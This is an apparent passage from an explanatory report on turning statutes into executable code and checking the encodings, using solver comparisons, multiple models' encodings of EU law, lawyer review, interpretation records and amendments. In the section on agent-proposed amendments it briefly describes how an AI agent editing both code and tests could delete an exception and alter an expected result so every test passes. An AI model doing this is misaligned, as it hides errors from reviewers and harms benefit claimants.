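Clark and Katz propose a check in which no language model decides the result. Their program uses a hand-built grammar of English to list every reading of a sentence, and a solver checks whether the translated formula matches one of them. "Every student read a book" has two readings, depending on whether they all read the same book, and the program accepts a formula for either. It made no mistakes on the altered formulas. But on ProofWriter it gave no verdict on 22% of the correct translations, and it covers only a controlled part of English. Long sentences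 can have thousands of grammatical analyses, so the method isn't ready for statutes.

### Comparing the prose clause by clause

The dropped age condition is easy to see when the original provision and the back-translation are side by side. Monty, a tool for translating programmers' comments into executable checks, automates that comparison with a technique called clausal coverage (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*). A model describes the code in prose, lists the substantive clauses of the original text and of the description, and checks whether each clause in one list has a match in the other. For the heating rule, it should find no match for "at least one member is 65 or older". The reverse comparison catches additions, such as a requirement to be retired.

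The model then gives a score from −1 (the texts conflict) to 1 (every clause matches). Monty averages eight such scores and discards the code if the average is below 0.6.

With the small model Qwen2.5-Coder, Monty's final answers were correct 91.6% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 75% for the model's first attempt. Some of that gain came because Monty declined to answer when no candidate scored well enough, and some because it ran the candidates against existing software, which an agency encoding a new law does not have.

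Liu's group also tested separately how well clause comparison ranked correct code above incorrect code. It scored 0.659, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking a model directly whether the code was right scored 0.622. A two-way test of whether each text follows from the other, similar to the drift measure for the Texas rules, scored 0.608. The two-way test did better on the 39 comments written by people (0.737 against 0.664). Statutes are also written by people, so it isn't clear which method would work better on law.

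Clause comparison is still worth adding to a roundtrip, because it checks against the original text again. It is less likely to help when the grammar is ambiguous. Both encodings of the Polish drink-driving article contain alcohol, drugs and a threat, so a description of either could match the article clause for clause.

### Encoding the same rule five times

A team can look for ambiguity by having a model encode the same text several times and checking whether the results differ. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this with 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. All 64 passed a roundtrip check, but when Claude Sonnet 4.6 encoded each one five times, with a setting that made its answers more varied, a solver found that the encodings of 12 requirements differed in meaning.

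Two of the 12 set the limit for air in the blood line, one for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and one for "200 to 400 mL/min". The encodings disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min, which belongs to both ranges. A benefit table with income bands of €0 to €10,000 and €10,000 to €20,000 would have the same flaw at €10,000.

Some of Hall and Eiers's counts can't be right, because they list 14 different versions of one requirement but made only five drafts of each. The flagged examples are more convincing than the statistics.

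Their next step doesn't suit enacted law. They had the model rewrite each ambiguous requirement until all five encodings agreed. For the air limit, the model put a flow of 200 in the lower range. In another requirement, where a pump had to deliver a drug "at the set rate or set volume", the model kept only the rate. An engineer can review and approve such a change, but an agency can't change a statute, so it can only record the ambiguity and choose a reading. A team that drafts text and code together could still use this step before the legislature votes.

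Hall and Eiers also used the solver to look for structural faults in the whole set of rules. `C` stands for background facts, such as "no age is negative", and `M` stands for those facts plus all the rules. A typical rule has the form "if `p`, then `q`".

| Audit | The solver looks for a case that satisfies | If no such case exists |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | `M` | The rules contradict each other |
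| Vacuousness | `C and p` | The rule can never apply |
| Violatability | `C and p and not q` | Nobody could ever break the rule |
| Redundancy | `M` without this rule, `and p and not q` | The other rules already cover it |

An allowance for households whose oldest member is both over 65 and under 18 would fail the vacuousness audit, because no household could meet both conditions. In the dialysis rules, the solver found two redundant requirements. One orders an alarm when blood pressure in the machine falls below a limit, but another requirement states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 units above that limit, so under the rules as written the alarm would never sound.

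The encoding had turned a requirement into a fact. If a legal encoding did the same with an agency's duty to decide on time, late decisions would be impossible in the encoding, so the redundancy audit would flag the rule about interest on them. None of these audits shows that a rule matches its source, because a rule with the wrong income limit can still be consistent, applicable, breakable and necessary.

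Repetition also works only if the model's interpretation varies between runs, and ChatGPT's never did for the drink-driving article. A different model may interpret the text differently.

### Finding every case on which two encodings differ

Julius Vernie and Matthias Grabmair compare encodings from different models in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*. They treat each encoding as a function that takes yes-or-no facts and returns yes or no, for example whether a practice is prohibited. For two encodings `f_A` and `f_B`, the disagreement function is

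```
d = f_A XOR f_B
```

XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so `d` is true in precisely the cases the encodings decide differently.

The drink-driving article is small enough to work out by hand. Encoding A is `(alcohol or drugs) and threat`, and encoding B is `alcohol or (drugs and threat)`. Three facts give eight cases:

| Alcohol | Drugs | Threat | A: punishable | B: punishable | A XOR B |
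|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | – |
| no | no | yes | no | no | – |
| no | yes | no | no | no | – |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| yes | no | no | no | yes | **differ** |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | – |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes | **differ** |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |

In both cases where A and B differ, the driver has drunk alcohol and poses no threat. Drugs make no difference, so a single pattern covers both cases:

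```
d = alcohol and not threat
```

Logicians call such a pattern a prime implicant. It fixes some of the facts so that the encodings disagree whatever the other facts are, and removing any fixed fact breaks that guarantee. Both facts are needed here, because the encodings agree about a driver who has been drinking and poses a threat, and about a sober driver who poses none. Vernie and Grabmair call such a pattern an "edge case", and a lawyer can judge this one without reading either program.

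Larger provisions have too many cases to list in a table. Instead, the solver finds one case where the encodings disagree, and the program removes every fact that isn't needed to guarantee the disagreement. The program then excludes the resulting pattern and searches again until no disagreements are left. One pair of encodings in the study produced 58,283 patterns.

#### Encodings that ask different questions

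The solver can compare two functions only if they use the same facts, and models seldom choose the same ones on their own. In an invented example from the study, two encodings decide whether an organisation may keep personal data. One uses a single fact for whether the person asked for erasure, while the other uses a separate fact for each channel through which the request can arrive. The method compares them on whether a request was made and ignores the channels.

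A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decides which parts of the encodings correspond. To measure how much a comparison covers, Vernie and Grabmair multiply the share of one encoding that it includes by the share of the other, then take the square root. In the example, the comparison includes all five parts of one encoding and five of the seven parts of the other, so the coverage is √(1 × 5/7), or about 0.85.

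The matching can be wrong. Claude matched consistently when it repeated the task, but nobody had a correct set of matches to check against, and Vernie and Grabmair noticed some parts that should have matched but didn't. A reported disagreement may therefore come from an error in the matching.

#### Ninety encodings of EU law

Nine models from nine companies each encoded ten provisions, including parts of the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act. The 90 encodings formed 360 pairs, 36 for each provision. Pairs with low coverage were nearly always equivalent because there was little to compare, so the study kept only the 304 pairs with coverage of at least 0.4.

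About half of those 304 pairs were equivalent. The others differed on at least one case, and often on many. The amount of shared structure barely predicted the number of edge cases, with a rank correlation of +0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even among the quarter of pairs with the highest coverage, only 42% were equivalent. This fits the Dutch permit study, in which drafts with the right layout often gave wrong results.

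Similarity may still matter despite the weak correlation. A comparison with higher coverage includes more of each encoding, so there are more places for a difference to appear, which could offset the effect of the greater similarity.

The pairs also aren't independent, since each encoding belongs to eight of them and one unusual encoding can make all eight differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro's encodings differed from the other model's in 71% of their pairs, and Qwen 3.5's did in 32%. The lower rate doesn't mean Qwen is more accurate, because an encoding can disagree with the rest and be right.

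### A legal dispute and a plain mistake

The study's most interesting disagreement concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as facial geometry, to infer their race, religion or other sensitive traits. An exception covers labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

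Four models encoded the law enforcement phrase as an exception of its own, so that any police use escapes the ban. Four others also required that the data had been lawfully acquired. (The ninth model's encoding had no comparable branch.) From the edge case, a model wrote a scenario about a company that sells police forces a system for inferring race from faces:

| Is the system prohibited? | Encodings by |
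|---|---|
| Yes | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7, Mistral Large 3 |
| No | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Qwen 3.5 |

The sentence is ambiguous in much the same way as the drink-driving article, and people disagree about it too. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one application of a single exception. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, argues that the wording supports a narrower reading. Vernie and Grabmair don't take a side. An agency that had asked only GPT-5.4 for an encoding would have received one answer, with no sign that the question was open.

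The case from the Unfair Contract Terms Directive is mostly a mistake. Under Article 3, a contract term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A term always counts as not individually negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore couldn't influence it. A business that claims to have negotiated a standard term must prove it.

In the scenario, a gym manager makes up a clause during a sign-up meeting that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer, Maria, has no chance to change it, and the gym can't prove that it negotiated the clause with her. Simplified, the encodings defined "not negotiated" in two ways:

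```python
drafted_in_advance or seller_cannot_prove_negotiation    # Claude, GLM
drafted_in_advance and seller_cannot_prove_negotiation   # Kimi
```

Because the manager improvised the clause, Kimi's version treats it as negotiated and therefore not unfair. Kimi had turned a burden-of-proof rule into an extra condition for protection. The GDPR agents had done much the same with the identity check.

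Vernie and Grabmair call the version with "or" correct, and it gives the better result for Maria. But its basis for that result is doubtful, because the directive's rule on proof refers to standard terms, and an improvised clause isn't obviously a standard term. A more direct reason is that Maria had no chance to influence the clause.

Kimi and GLM also shared an error. Both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, but the directive gives it only as one situation in which a term always counts as non-negotiated. Comparing the two encodings can't reveal this error, because their XOR is false wherever both make the same mistake.

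### What agreement proves

Models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

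*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. When the three models forecast 568 events, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. One likely cause is that they learned from much of the same public internet text. For law, that text could include the same popular summaries of a statute, with the same omissions.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose two models each misread 20% of provisions, and each provision has three equally likely misreadings. If the models err independently, they make the same mistake on 1.3% of provisions and are both right on 64%. When they agree on an encoding, it is therefore wrong about 2% of the time. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 15% of provisions and make the same misreading in 60% of those cases. They then share a mistake on 9% of provisions and are both right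 on 75%, so an encoding they agree on is wrong about 11% of the time. Agreement is still useful, since either model alone is wrong 20% of the time.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a commercial Amazon service that checks whether statements follow from a written policy. The service first encodes the policy, then has three models translate each statement into logic, and a solver compares the translations. In a test, requiring all three to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169, out of 1,131 statements that should have been approved. Some of the ten remaining wrong approvals may come from errors in the encoded policy, which agreement about the statements can't correct.

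When the models' encodings disagree, they can't all match the same reading of the law, but the solver can't determine which ones depart from it, or whether the law has a single settled reading. Counting votes doesn't help, because a four-to-four split doesn't make two readings equally strong, and a lone differing encoding may be the only one that includes an exception. In the EU study, each model was given only the text of the provision. A recital, an official guideline or a court decision might have settled some of the disagreements, so a reviewer needs to check those sources.

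*NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models write formal versions of a text, then uses the differences in meaning between them to guide revisions until the models converge. That makes sense for an engineering specification with one intended meaning. On the AI Act exception, it would hide the dispute, because the models would settle on one reading and leave no record of the other. On driving law, the system's main limitation was that the models had no basic terms for some of what the law describes. Comparing models can't fix this, because several models that lack a term for "lawfully acquired" will agree on a rule that leaves it out.

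Vernie and Grabmair's method does not require the encodings to come from language models. They suggest using it on encodings written by people, which could make it possible to compare the versions of one benefit rule that agencies, vendors and civil-society groups now maintain separately. Programmers in different organisations are less likely than language models to share the same training, although they may all have worked from the same agency manual.

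## Legal review, traceability and amendment

A solver can find a household for which two encodings of the heating allowance give different results, but someone who knows the law has to decide which result is right. That person is often a lawyer who doesn't read code. How much the lawyer notices depends partly on how the project presents the encoding.

### Four ways to show an encoding to a lawyer

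Suppose an AI agent has made the exception in the heating allowance too wide, so that the code excludes all tenants:

```python
if income < 20000 and oldest >= 65 and not is_tenant:
    return 300
return 0
```

A project could show this to a lawyer in at least four forms:

| Form | What the lawyer sees | What the form can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Code beside the statute | `is_tenant` next to "if its rent includes heating" | Provisions that nobody collected, and how the application form asks for each fact |
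| Plain-language restatement | "Tenants do not receive the allowance" | Differences between the restatement and the code |
| Decision table | A column headed "Tenant" and a row that pays €0 | The meaning of the headings, and the setting for overlapping rows |
| Concrete scenario | A tenant whose rent includes heating gets €0 | Every household outside the scenario |

A careful lawyer could spot the error in any of the first three, but would find nothing to object to in the scenario, because €0 is the right amount for that tenant.

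One correct result is weak evidence that the rest of the program is correct. Households differ in whether their income is below the limit, whether they have a member aged 65 or over, and whether they own their home, rent with heating included, or rent without it. That makes 12 kinds of household, and the faulty program is right about 11 of them. The twelfth kind, poor older tenants who pay for their own heating, would all lose the allowance.

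Agencies still rely heavily on test scenarios. *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) found that they were the main method of validation in various parts of the French administration. Scenarios suit lawyers, who are trained to apply the law to particular facts. But the French income tax program has thousands of possible inputs, and every combination that triggers a different provision needs its own test. Lawyers often have to choose these tests without access to the code.

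Merigoux therefore recommends reviewing the code as well. Catala's compiler can produce a PDF of the program for lawyers to check, according to OCaml's *package catala*.

Notes and restatements can mislead a reviewer who relies on them instead of the statute. Legalese's *Legislative Ingestion with LLM*, a tutorial for the language L4, includes a rule that disqualifies charity governors who have an unspent conviction for an offence "involving dishonesty or deception". The finished code omits deception from both the name of the field it checks, `involvesDishonesty`, and the comment above it, "Unspent conviction for dishonesty".

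A lawyer who compared the comment with the code would find that they match, and would notice the omission only by checking them against the statute. The tutorial's review checklist does include confirming that the rules capture all conditions. The Digital Government Hub favours letting people review the law, the plain-language logic and the code together, which would make such omissions easier to find.

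### Lawyer and programmer in pairs

The Catala group has a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. They take a small piece of law, and the programmer proposes a rough translation. The lawyer tries to think of a situation it handles wrongly. In Merigoux's example, a programmer working on social benefits assumes that every child belongs to one household. The lawyer asks about children whose separated parents share custody, and the two look for a provision that covers them. They repeat this until the lawyer has no more objections.

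The method depends on a language that both people can follow. In Observatoire IA Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, Huttner, a lawyer who helped design Catala, explains that teaching Python to a lawyer is complicated and that the designers wanted a language people could use without formal programming training.

Working together also avoids some of the information loss that occurs when a lawyer hands over a document, as with the incomplete flowcharts in the bankruptcy experiment. A pair can still share a misreading, so a second lawyer who took no part in the work should review the result.

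#### Re-creating French housing benefits

The largest test of pair work concerned French housing benefits, which go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) wanted to compare the official software with the law. The family benefits agency, CNAF, had published its older program, but the researchers found the code unreadable. A newer program was unpublished and written in a proprietary language. They therefore decided to write their own version from the legal texts.

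A lawyer and a programmer turned 106 pages of law into 7,000 lines of code. They spent 50 hours coding together, and the project took another 120 hours of legal research and other programming. The total effort was one and a half to two person-months.

Writing their own version helped the researchers notice choices in the official system that had spread to its application forms:

- The form asked for the date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this made the calculation easier.
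- It simplified the applicant's family situation in a way that could confuse people.
- A borderline case between two kinds of housing benefit came out in the applicant's favour, possibly without anyone having noticed.

The researchers could not follow the official code and had to infer these choices, which explains the "probably" and "possibly". *Rules, Computation and Politics*, an article from the same study, sorts developers' unnoticed choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

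The pair also found mistakes in the law. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of values. They reported both problems, and the government corrected them in an order of 29 July 2022. A reviewer who compared the amount with the cited text, but did not check whether it made sense, would have approved €459.

The researchers interviewed ten officials from the ministries that oversee CNAF and learned that engineers, not lawyers, wrote the housing benefit regulations. If CNAF said it couldn't implement a rule, the ministry rewrote the rule. The ministries couldn't easily judge whether CNAF was right, because they had no access to its source code and lacked the expertise to inspect it. Merigoux and colleagues built a simulator for the drafters that explains each step of a calculation and points to the relevant law.

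### Blawx and the irrigation channel

Blawx is an open-source tool in which users build rules by dragging blocks into place. *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT* (Perron and Logie, 2024) describes using it to encode the definition of "navigable water" in the Canadian Navigable Waters Act. Perron and Logie are Canadian government lawyers, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Perron wrote the code and Logie checked the interpretive choices.

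The relevant text is about half a page long. Section 2.01 provides, "for greater certainty", that the definition does not include artificial irrigation channels or drainage ditches. That phrase normally introduces a clause that only clarifies what the law already means. Perron and Logie decided that this clause created an exception and encoded it as one.

Another government lawyer, who knew the act well, then pointed out that some artificial irrigation channels resemble ordinary navigable waters in size and function. Canadian courts read a provision in its context and in light of its purpose, so those channels might count as navigable. Perron and Logie narrowed the exception so that it no longer covered them.

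The specialist raised a point that two lawyers had missed. The new reading is debatable because section 2.01 itself contains no such limit. Perron and Logie consider it likely correct but accept that further research could change their minds.

They also had Blawx list the ways a body of water could count as navigable, which gave 12 results, and the ways it could fail to, which gave 16. One of the 12 was an irrigation channel that resembles a navigable water, so a reviewer could find the narrowed exception without reading any code. Lawyers can read all 28 results, but not the far larger output of a tool like CUTECat.

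Blawx explains each result and separates known facts from assumptions, although a bug made some explanations repeat "it is not true". Perron and Logie report that all the answers in their tests were accurate, but they judged accuracy against their own interpretation, so the tests show that Blawx correctly applied their encoding of the rules. A court that read section 2.01 literally would disagree with them about the channel. Perron and Logie also tested two ChatGPT models from 2024, which made errors about the act, but those models are long out of date.

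### What reviewers miss

Reviewers in these projects found real problems, but the projects don't estimate how many problems reviewers miss. Related evidence is limited. Wiles at first missed the errors in three of four translations, but that was one person working with one old model. In the contract study by Wang and colleagues, even annotators trained in formal reasoning often disagreed, so reviewers may disagree about what counts as an error.

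AI drafts could make reviewers less careful. Wang and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people trust a result too much because a formal system produced it. An agent's draft also tends to look finished, with tidy names and a comment for every rule. A reviewer who sees the draft before interpreting the regulation may not think of another reading.

The Digital Government Hub hopes that people will check AI-written logic and code instead of programming it themselves. Reviewers need the right knowledge to do that, but in the Georgetown team's experiments, the two people who scored the models' answers and summaries weren't experts in the states' policies.

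An agency could measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting known ones in some drafts. If the reviewers found only 12 of 20, the agency should expect them to miss many real errors too. It could also ask the reviewing lawyer to write down the possible readings of a provision before opening the draft.

### Letting a solver choose the questions

A lawyer who has to check every assumption in a large encoding will probably run out of time or attention. Wang and colleagues propose using a solver to find the smallest sets of extra assumptions that would settle a question, and showing the lawyer only those. For the contract that allows use of information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", the lawyer might have to decide only whether the agreement states that purpose.

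The proposal borrows the idea of a minimal correction subset. In its usual form, this concerns assumptions to remove, not assumptions to add:

```
F        a set of statements that contradict each other
C        a minimal correction subset of F
F \ C    the statements left after removing C, which are consistent
```

"Minimal" means that removing only part of `C` would leave a contradiction. A set of statements can have several such subsets.

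The retired couple with back pay can illustrate this. Both are 70 and they pay for their own heating. They received €22,000 last year, including €3,000 that the pension fund owed them from an earlier year, and paid €2,500 in tax. The program refuses them the allowance, but a reviewer thinks they should get it. The solver treats the €20,000 limit, the facts and the reviewer's result as fixed. It then checks which of the encoding's recorded assumptions stand in the way:

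| Assumption removed | Income if the opposite holds | Can the couple qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Back pay counts in the year of payment | €19,000 | Yes |
| Income means income before tax | €19,500 | Yes |
| Age counts on 31 December | €22,000 | No |

The first two assumptions are each a minimal correction subset, so the lawyer gets two questions, one about back pay and one about tax. The lawyer gets no question about age because it makes no difference to this couple. If a court had already ruled on back pay for a similar benefit, the lawyer could answer the first question quickly.

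The solver can't determine which assumption is legally wrong, or whether the reviewer is wrong instead. It also works only with assumptions that somebody has written as separate statements. If the agent had just named an input `income`, the lawyer would never have seen the question about tax. Without a trial involving lawyers, it isn't clear whether the method would save them time or improve their decisions.

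### Recording an interpretive choice

Once a lawyer has answered such a question, the project should keep the answer where the next reviewer will find it. A useful record identifies the provision, the readings considered, the choice, the reason, the authority for it and the date. It should also link to the code and tests that depend on the choice, so that the encoding is traceable. Without that link, a later programmer who finds an exception in the code can't tell whether it came from the statute, a lawyer or a guess.

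The irrigation channel decision would look like this as a record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provision | Canadian Navigable Waters Act, section 2.01, English and French versions |
| Readings considered | 1. The section only clarifies the definition. 2. It excludes all artificial irrigation channels and drainage ditches. 3. It excludes only those that don't resemble navigable waters in size and function. |
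| Choice | Reading 3 |
| Reason | Some artificial channels closely resemble waters that people commonly consider navigable |
| Authority | The rule of interpretation in *Rizzo & Rizzo Shoes* (Supreme Court of Canada, 1998), and advice from a government lawyer who knew the act. No official interpretation. |
| Date | Not stated, but before the article appeared in December 2024 |
| Code affected | The rule for section 2.01 and the statement that lets it override section 2 |
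| Tests | A channel that resembles a navigable water, and one that doesn't |

The entry for authority shows that the choice rests on a general principle and one colleague's advice, so a court ruling on section 2.01 would outweigh it. The date is also missing, so a later reader can't be sure which rulings or guidance the lawyers could have known about.

Small choices also need a short comment. Perron and Logie wrote "His Majesty" in their code where the act has "Her Majesty", because Canada's Interpretation Act makes the terms interchangeable. Without a comment explaining this, every new reviewer might question the difference.

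Often no court has considered the question. Merigoux suggests a special court that would rule on hypothetical cases. A tax authority could send it a batch of difficult situations before releasing its software. The rulings would guide the programmers but carry less weight than decisions in real disputes. Until something like this exists, many records will have to name an agency's lawyer as the highest authority.

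### When the law changes

Merigoux and colleagues point out that, with ordinary software development, programs that apply the law are difficult to adapt as new legislation keeps arriving. Even a simple amendment takes several steps. Suppose the legislature raises the income limit for the heating allowance from €20,000 to €22,000, starting with the 2027 allowance.

The agency first has to find the affected code. Catala's layout helps, but in other programs the limit may appear in several places, such as the calculation, the online form and the letter that explains a refusal. The agency also has to look for indirect effects. If anyone who receives the heating allowance can get a transport discount, raising the limit makes more people eligible for the discount, although nobody has amended the discount rule.

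The interpretation of a statute can change without any change to its text. If a court rules that "income" means income after tax, comparing versions of the statute will show no difference. An agency can find the affected code only if its records list the places that depend on the earlier interpretation.

The agency has to keep the old version because someone may appeal in 2028 against a decision about 2026, and the program will then need the €20,000 limit. If the court's ruling applies to earlier years, the program may also need a different reading of "income" from the one it used at the time. For each version of a rule, the agency should store the period it covers and the date the agency adopted it. With both, it can calculate what the household should have received and reproduce what the program originally decided.

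After the change, the agency reruns its tests. The results for 2026 should stay the same. A household with an income of €20,000 that meets the other conditions should still get €0 for 2026 but should now get €300 for 2027, so one of the expected results also has to change.

#### If an agent proposes the change

An agent could do much of this work and submit it as a pull request. As Merigoux explains, a pull request is a proposed change that shows which parts of the code would change, usually with a description for the reviewer. The agent should edit only the rules that the amendment affects. If it rewrote the whole encoding, it could alter earlier interpretations of provisions that the legislature had not changed, and the lawyer would have to review everything again.

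The solver method that compared rival encodings of EU law could also compare the old and new versions of one encoding. Suppose the agent raises the limit correctly but accidentally deletes the exception for rents that include heating. The solver would find two groups of households with a member aged 65 or over whose results differ:

| Income | Heating in rent | Old result | New result | Did the amendment require this? |
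|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 to €21,999 | no | €0 | €300 | Yes |
| Below €22,000 | yes | €0 | €300 | No |

A lawyer can see from the second row that something has gone wrong, without reading the code. Like a comparison of rival encodings, this comparison misses shared errors, so it can't replace the original review.

The agent also needs the interpretation records, or it may choose a new reading of "income" while changing the limit. But it shouldn't treat these records as permanent. If the amendment had also defined income as income after tax, the agency would have to retire any record that chose income before tax, and the agent should flag the conflict for a lawyer.

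Legalese advises keeping versions of both the legislation and the code, and recording the model and prompts used to write a draft. These records help an agency investigate a mistake, but the same prompts may not reproduce the draft after a model update, so the agency also has to save the code.

An agent that can edit both the code and the tests can make a wrong update pass. If it deleted the exception for tenants whose rent includes heating and changed the expected result for such a tenant from €0 to €300, every test would pass. A person should therefore check each changed expected result against the amended provision and approve it separately.

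## Compliance by design: when the encoding enforces the rule

A lawyer who approves an encoding needs to know how the organisation will use it. The code for the heating allowance could run in a public calculator, in a yearly review of past payments or in the payment system. Suppose the code contains the misreading that excludes every tenant. A 70-year-old tenant with an income of €15,000 pays for her own heating, so the law entitles her to €300.

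| Use | What the program does | Effect of the error on the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows households what they may receive | She sees €0, but she can still apply and an official can still pay her |
| Audit | Checks payments the agency has already made | It flags her €300 as an overpayment, and an official may spot the mistake before asking for the money back |
| Blocking | Releases or stops each payment | She gets nothing until somebody overrides the program or corrects it |

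A misreading usually does more harm when code blocks an action than when it gives advice or reviews the action afterwards, because fewer people have a chance to catch the error before it takes effect. But there are exceptions. A tenant who trusts the calculator's wrong answer may never apply, which leaves her with no decision to appeal. Australia's robodebt system reviewed payments already made, but it did enormous harm because it raised debts automatically.

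Software's advice can also turn into a decision without anyone planning it. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, asks whether a human decision based on software should count as automated if, for instance, the official doesn't understand the result or has no power to depart from it. An agency that calls its program advisory should therefore check how often its staff overrule it.

### Checking business processes against rules

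Researchers were working on compliance by design long before language models could write code, often studying companies' internal procedures. Their method starts from a process model, a diagram of an organisation's tasks and the orders in which they can happen. They attach to each task the facts it makes true, and encode the duties separately. A program then follows the possible paths through the diagram and lists the duties each one breaches.

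The agency in the earlier example has a 30-day deadline and must pay interest on late decisions. Its diagram has one path on which the official decides on day 20, and another on which the official asks for a missing lease and decides on day 45. The program would report that the slower path misses the deadline and has no step for paying interest. The agency could add that step before anybody applies.

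This check covers only the diagram, which staff don't always follow, so organisations also check the process as it runs or review its logs afterwards. *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, by Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, describes workflow systems that consult a database of legal clauses before they start an action. AI agents can now draft those clauses, which people used to write by hand. This makes it easier to enforce many more rules this way, including rules that are poorly suited to it.

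### Can a company build privacy law into its software?

The best-known objection concerns the draft GDPR, which introduced a duty of data protection by design. Koops and Leenes (2013), in *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded*, considered what would happen if companies took this duty to mean embedding the legal requirements in their software. They identified five complications and concluded that regulators shouldn't interpret the duty that way. They thought fostering the right mindset in the people who develop and run the systems might be more productive.

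Much of the difficulty comes from how the law works. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues describe its basic rule as "yes, but": a company may process personal data if it meets conditions that depend on its purposes and on the risks to people. Bygrave (2017) writes in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* that the final Article 25 requires companies to integrate the core principles of data protection into the development of their systems. But the article also allows organisational measures and has companies weigh the cost of a measure against the risk. A program can't weigh these unless someone has already decided how much each factor counts.

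Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues reply that companies can build law into their products more flexibly, by "softcoding" it. Their example is a prototype toy robot that moves around a family's home, takes a picture every few seconds and plays a song when it recognises a child. Children can consent to data processing at 15 in France and at 13 in Belgium. If programmers write 15 into the robot's code, a family that moves from France to Belgium needs new software. A softcoded robot looks up the age in a public document that both people and machines can read, and asks for consent again if the age has changed. Users can inspect the document and adapt the settings.

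Enforcing a rule through its encoding works well for ages, deadlines and amounts. But the law also limits data collection to what is necessary for the purpose, and encoding that rule doesn't settle whether a robot needs a picture every few seconds. Tamò-Larrieux's group accept that nobody can yet formalise the whole GDPR, and limit their proposal to the parts that apply regardless of context.

Softcoding also has risks. A wrong age in the public document would reach every robot that uses it, and a company that controls the settings could loosen them. Koops and Leenes had already noted that separating rules from the program makes the rules easier to change, so flexibility alone doesn't answer their objection.

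### Room to disobey and to object

Hildebrandt's objection, which goes beyond privacy, is that self-executing code combines steps that written law keeps separate. Under written law, a legislature enacts a rule, officials apply it, and an independent court settles what it means if somebody disagrees. With self-executing code, the programmer fixes the interpretation while writing the code, and the computer applies that interpretation every time. The programmer also has to remove ambiguity in advance, and can do so only for situations that somebody foresaw. The rule therefore loses the open texture that lets a court fit an old rule to a new case.

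Hildebrandt, in *Legal Protection by Design*, argues that a rule nobody can disobey is "discipline or administration" rather than law. A driver who crosses a red light to escape a skidding lorry can explain that choice to a court. If the car is built so that it can't cross a red light, the driver can't make that choice or defend it.

She doesn't reject coded rules altogether. Under what she calls legal protection by design, a system's builders must include ways to challenge it. Outsiders need to be able to test the system, because a result is hard to contest without knowing how the system reached it. She gives open-source code as one way to allow such testing, and cites the logs and human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires as examples of built-in protection. COHUBICOL, her research project on computational law, notes that if nobody publishes the code before deployment, people learn of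 a rule only when it runs.

One reply is that the argument about disobedience fits some rules better than others. A household can't disobey the conditions for a heating allowance under any system, since the agency either pays or doesn't. The household needs a reason for the refusal, an official who can release the payment and a court that can overrule both.

Even a good appeal takes time, and a tenant who wins in June has still spent the winter without the money. The sensible design depends on which mistake is easier to correct. For small payments, an agency could pay first and audit later, but a hospital system should check before it sends a patient's records to a stranger, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

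### What recent systems have achieved

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for finding violations in completed cases. GPT-5 encodes each legal provision in three parts: when it applies, what counts as compliance, and how the outcome affects other provisions. A verifier scores the draft on five criteria and sends back comments, for up to ten rounds. The finished encoding includes a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers for each case. Ordinary code then works out which articles the organisation violated.

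| Law | Recall | F1 | F1 of the next best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 84.5% | 90.7% | 87.6% |
| GDPR | 74.7% | 61.2% | 57.8% |
| South Korea's privacy act | 80.0% | 55.3% | 43.0% |

Recall is the share of actual violations that the system found. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of reported violations that were correct.

The Korean test comes closest to measuring success against the law, because it uses 406 real decisions by the country's privacy regulator and treats the regulator's findings as the right answers, though a court might disagree with some of them. The cases for the other two laws came from an existing benchmark that mixes court cases, privacy policies and invented situations based on official compliance toolkits.

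Recall of 80% and an F1 of 55.3% imply a precision of about 42%, so more than half of the reported Korean violations weren't among the regulator's findings, though some may be real breaches that the regulator didn't examine. An auditor who reviews every report could tolerate that error rate, but a system that blocked actions based on the same reports would be wrong more often than right. Its precision would probably be lower in daily use, because most of what a company does is lawful, while these cases had already reached a regulator.

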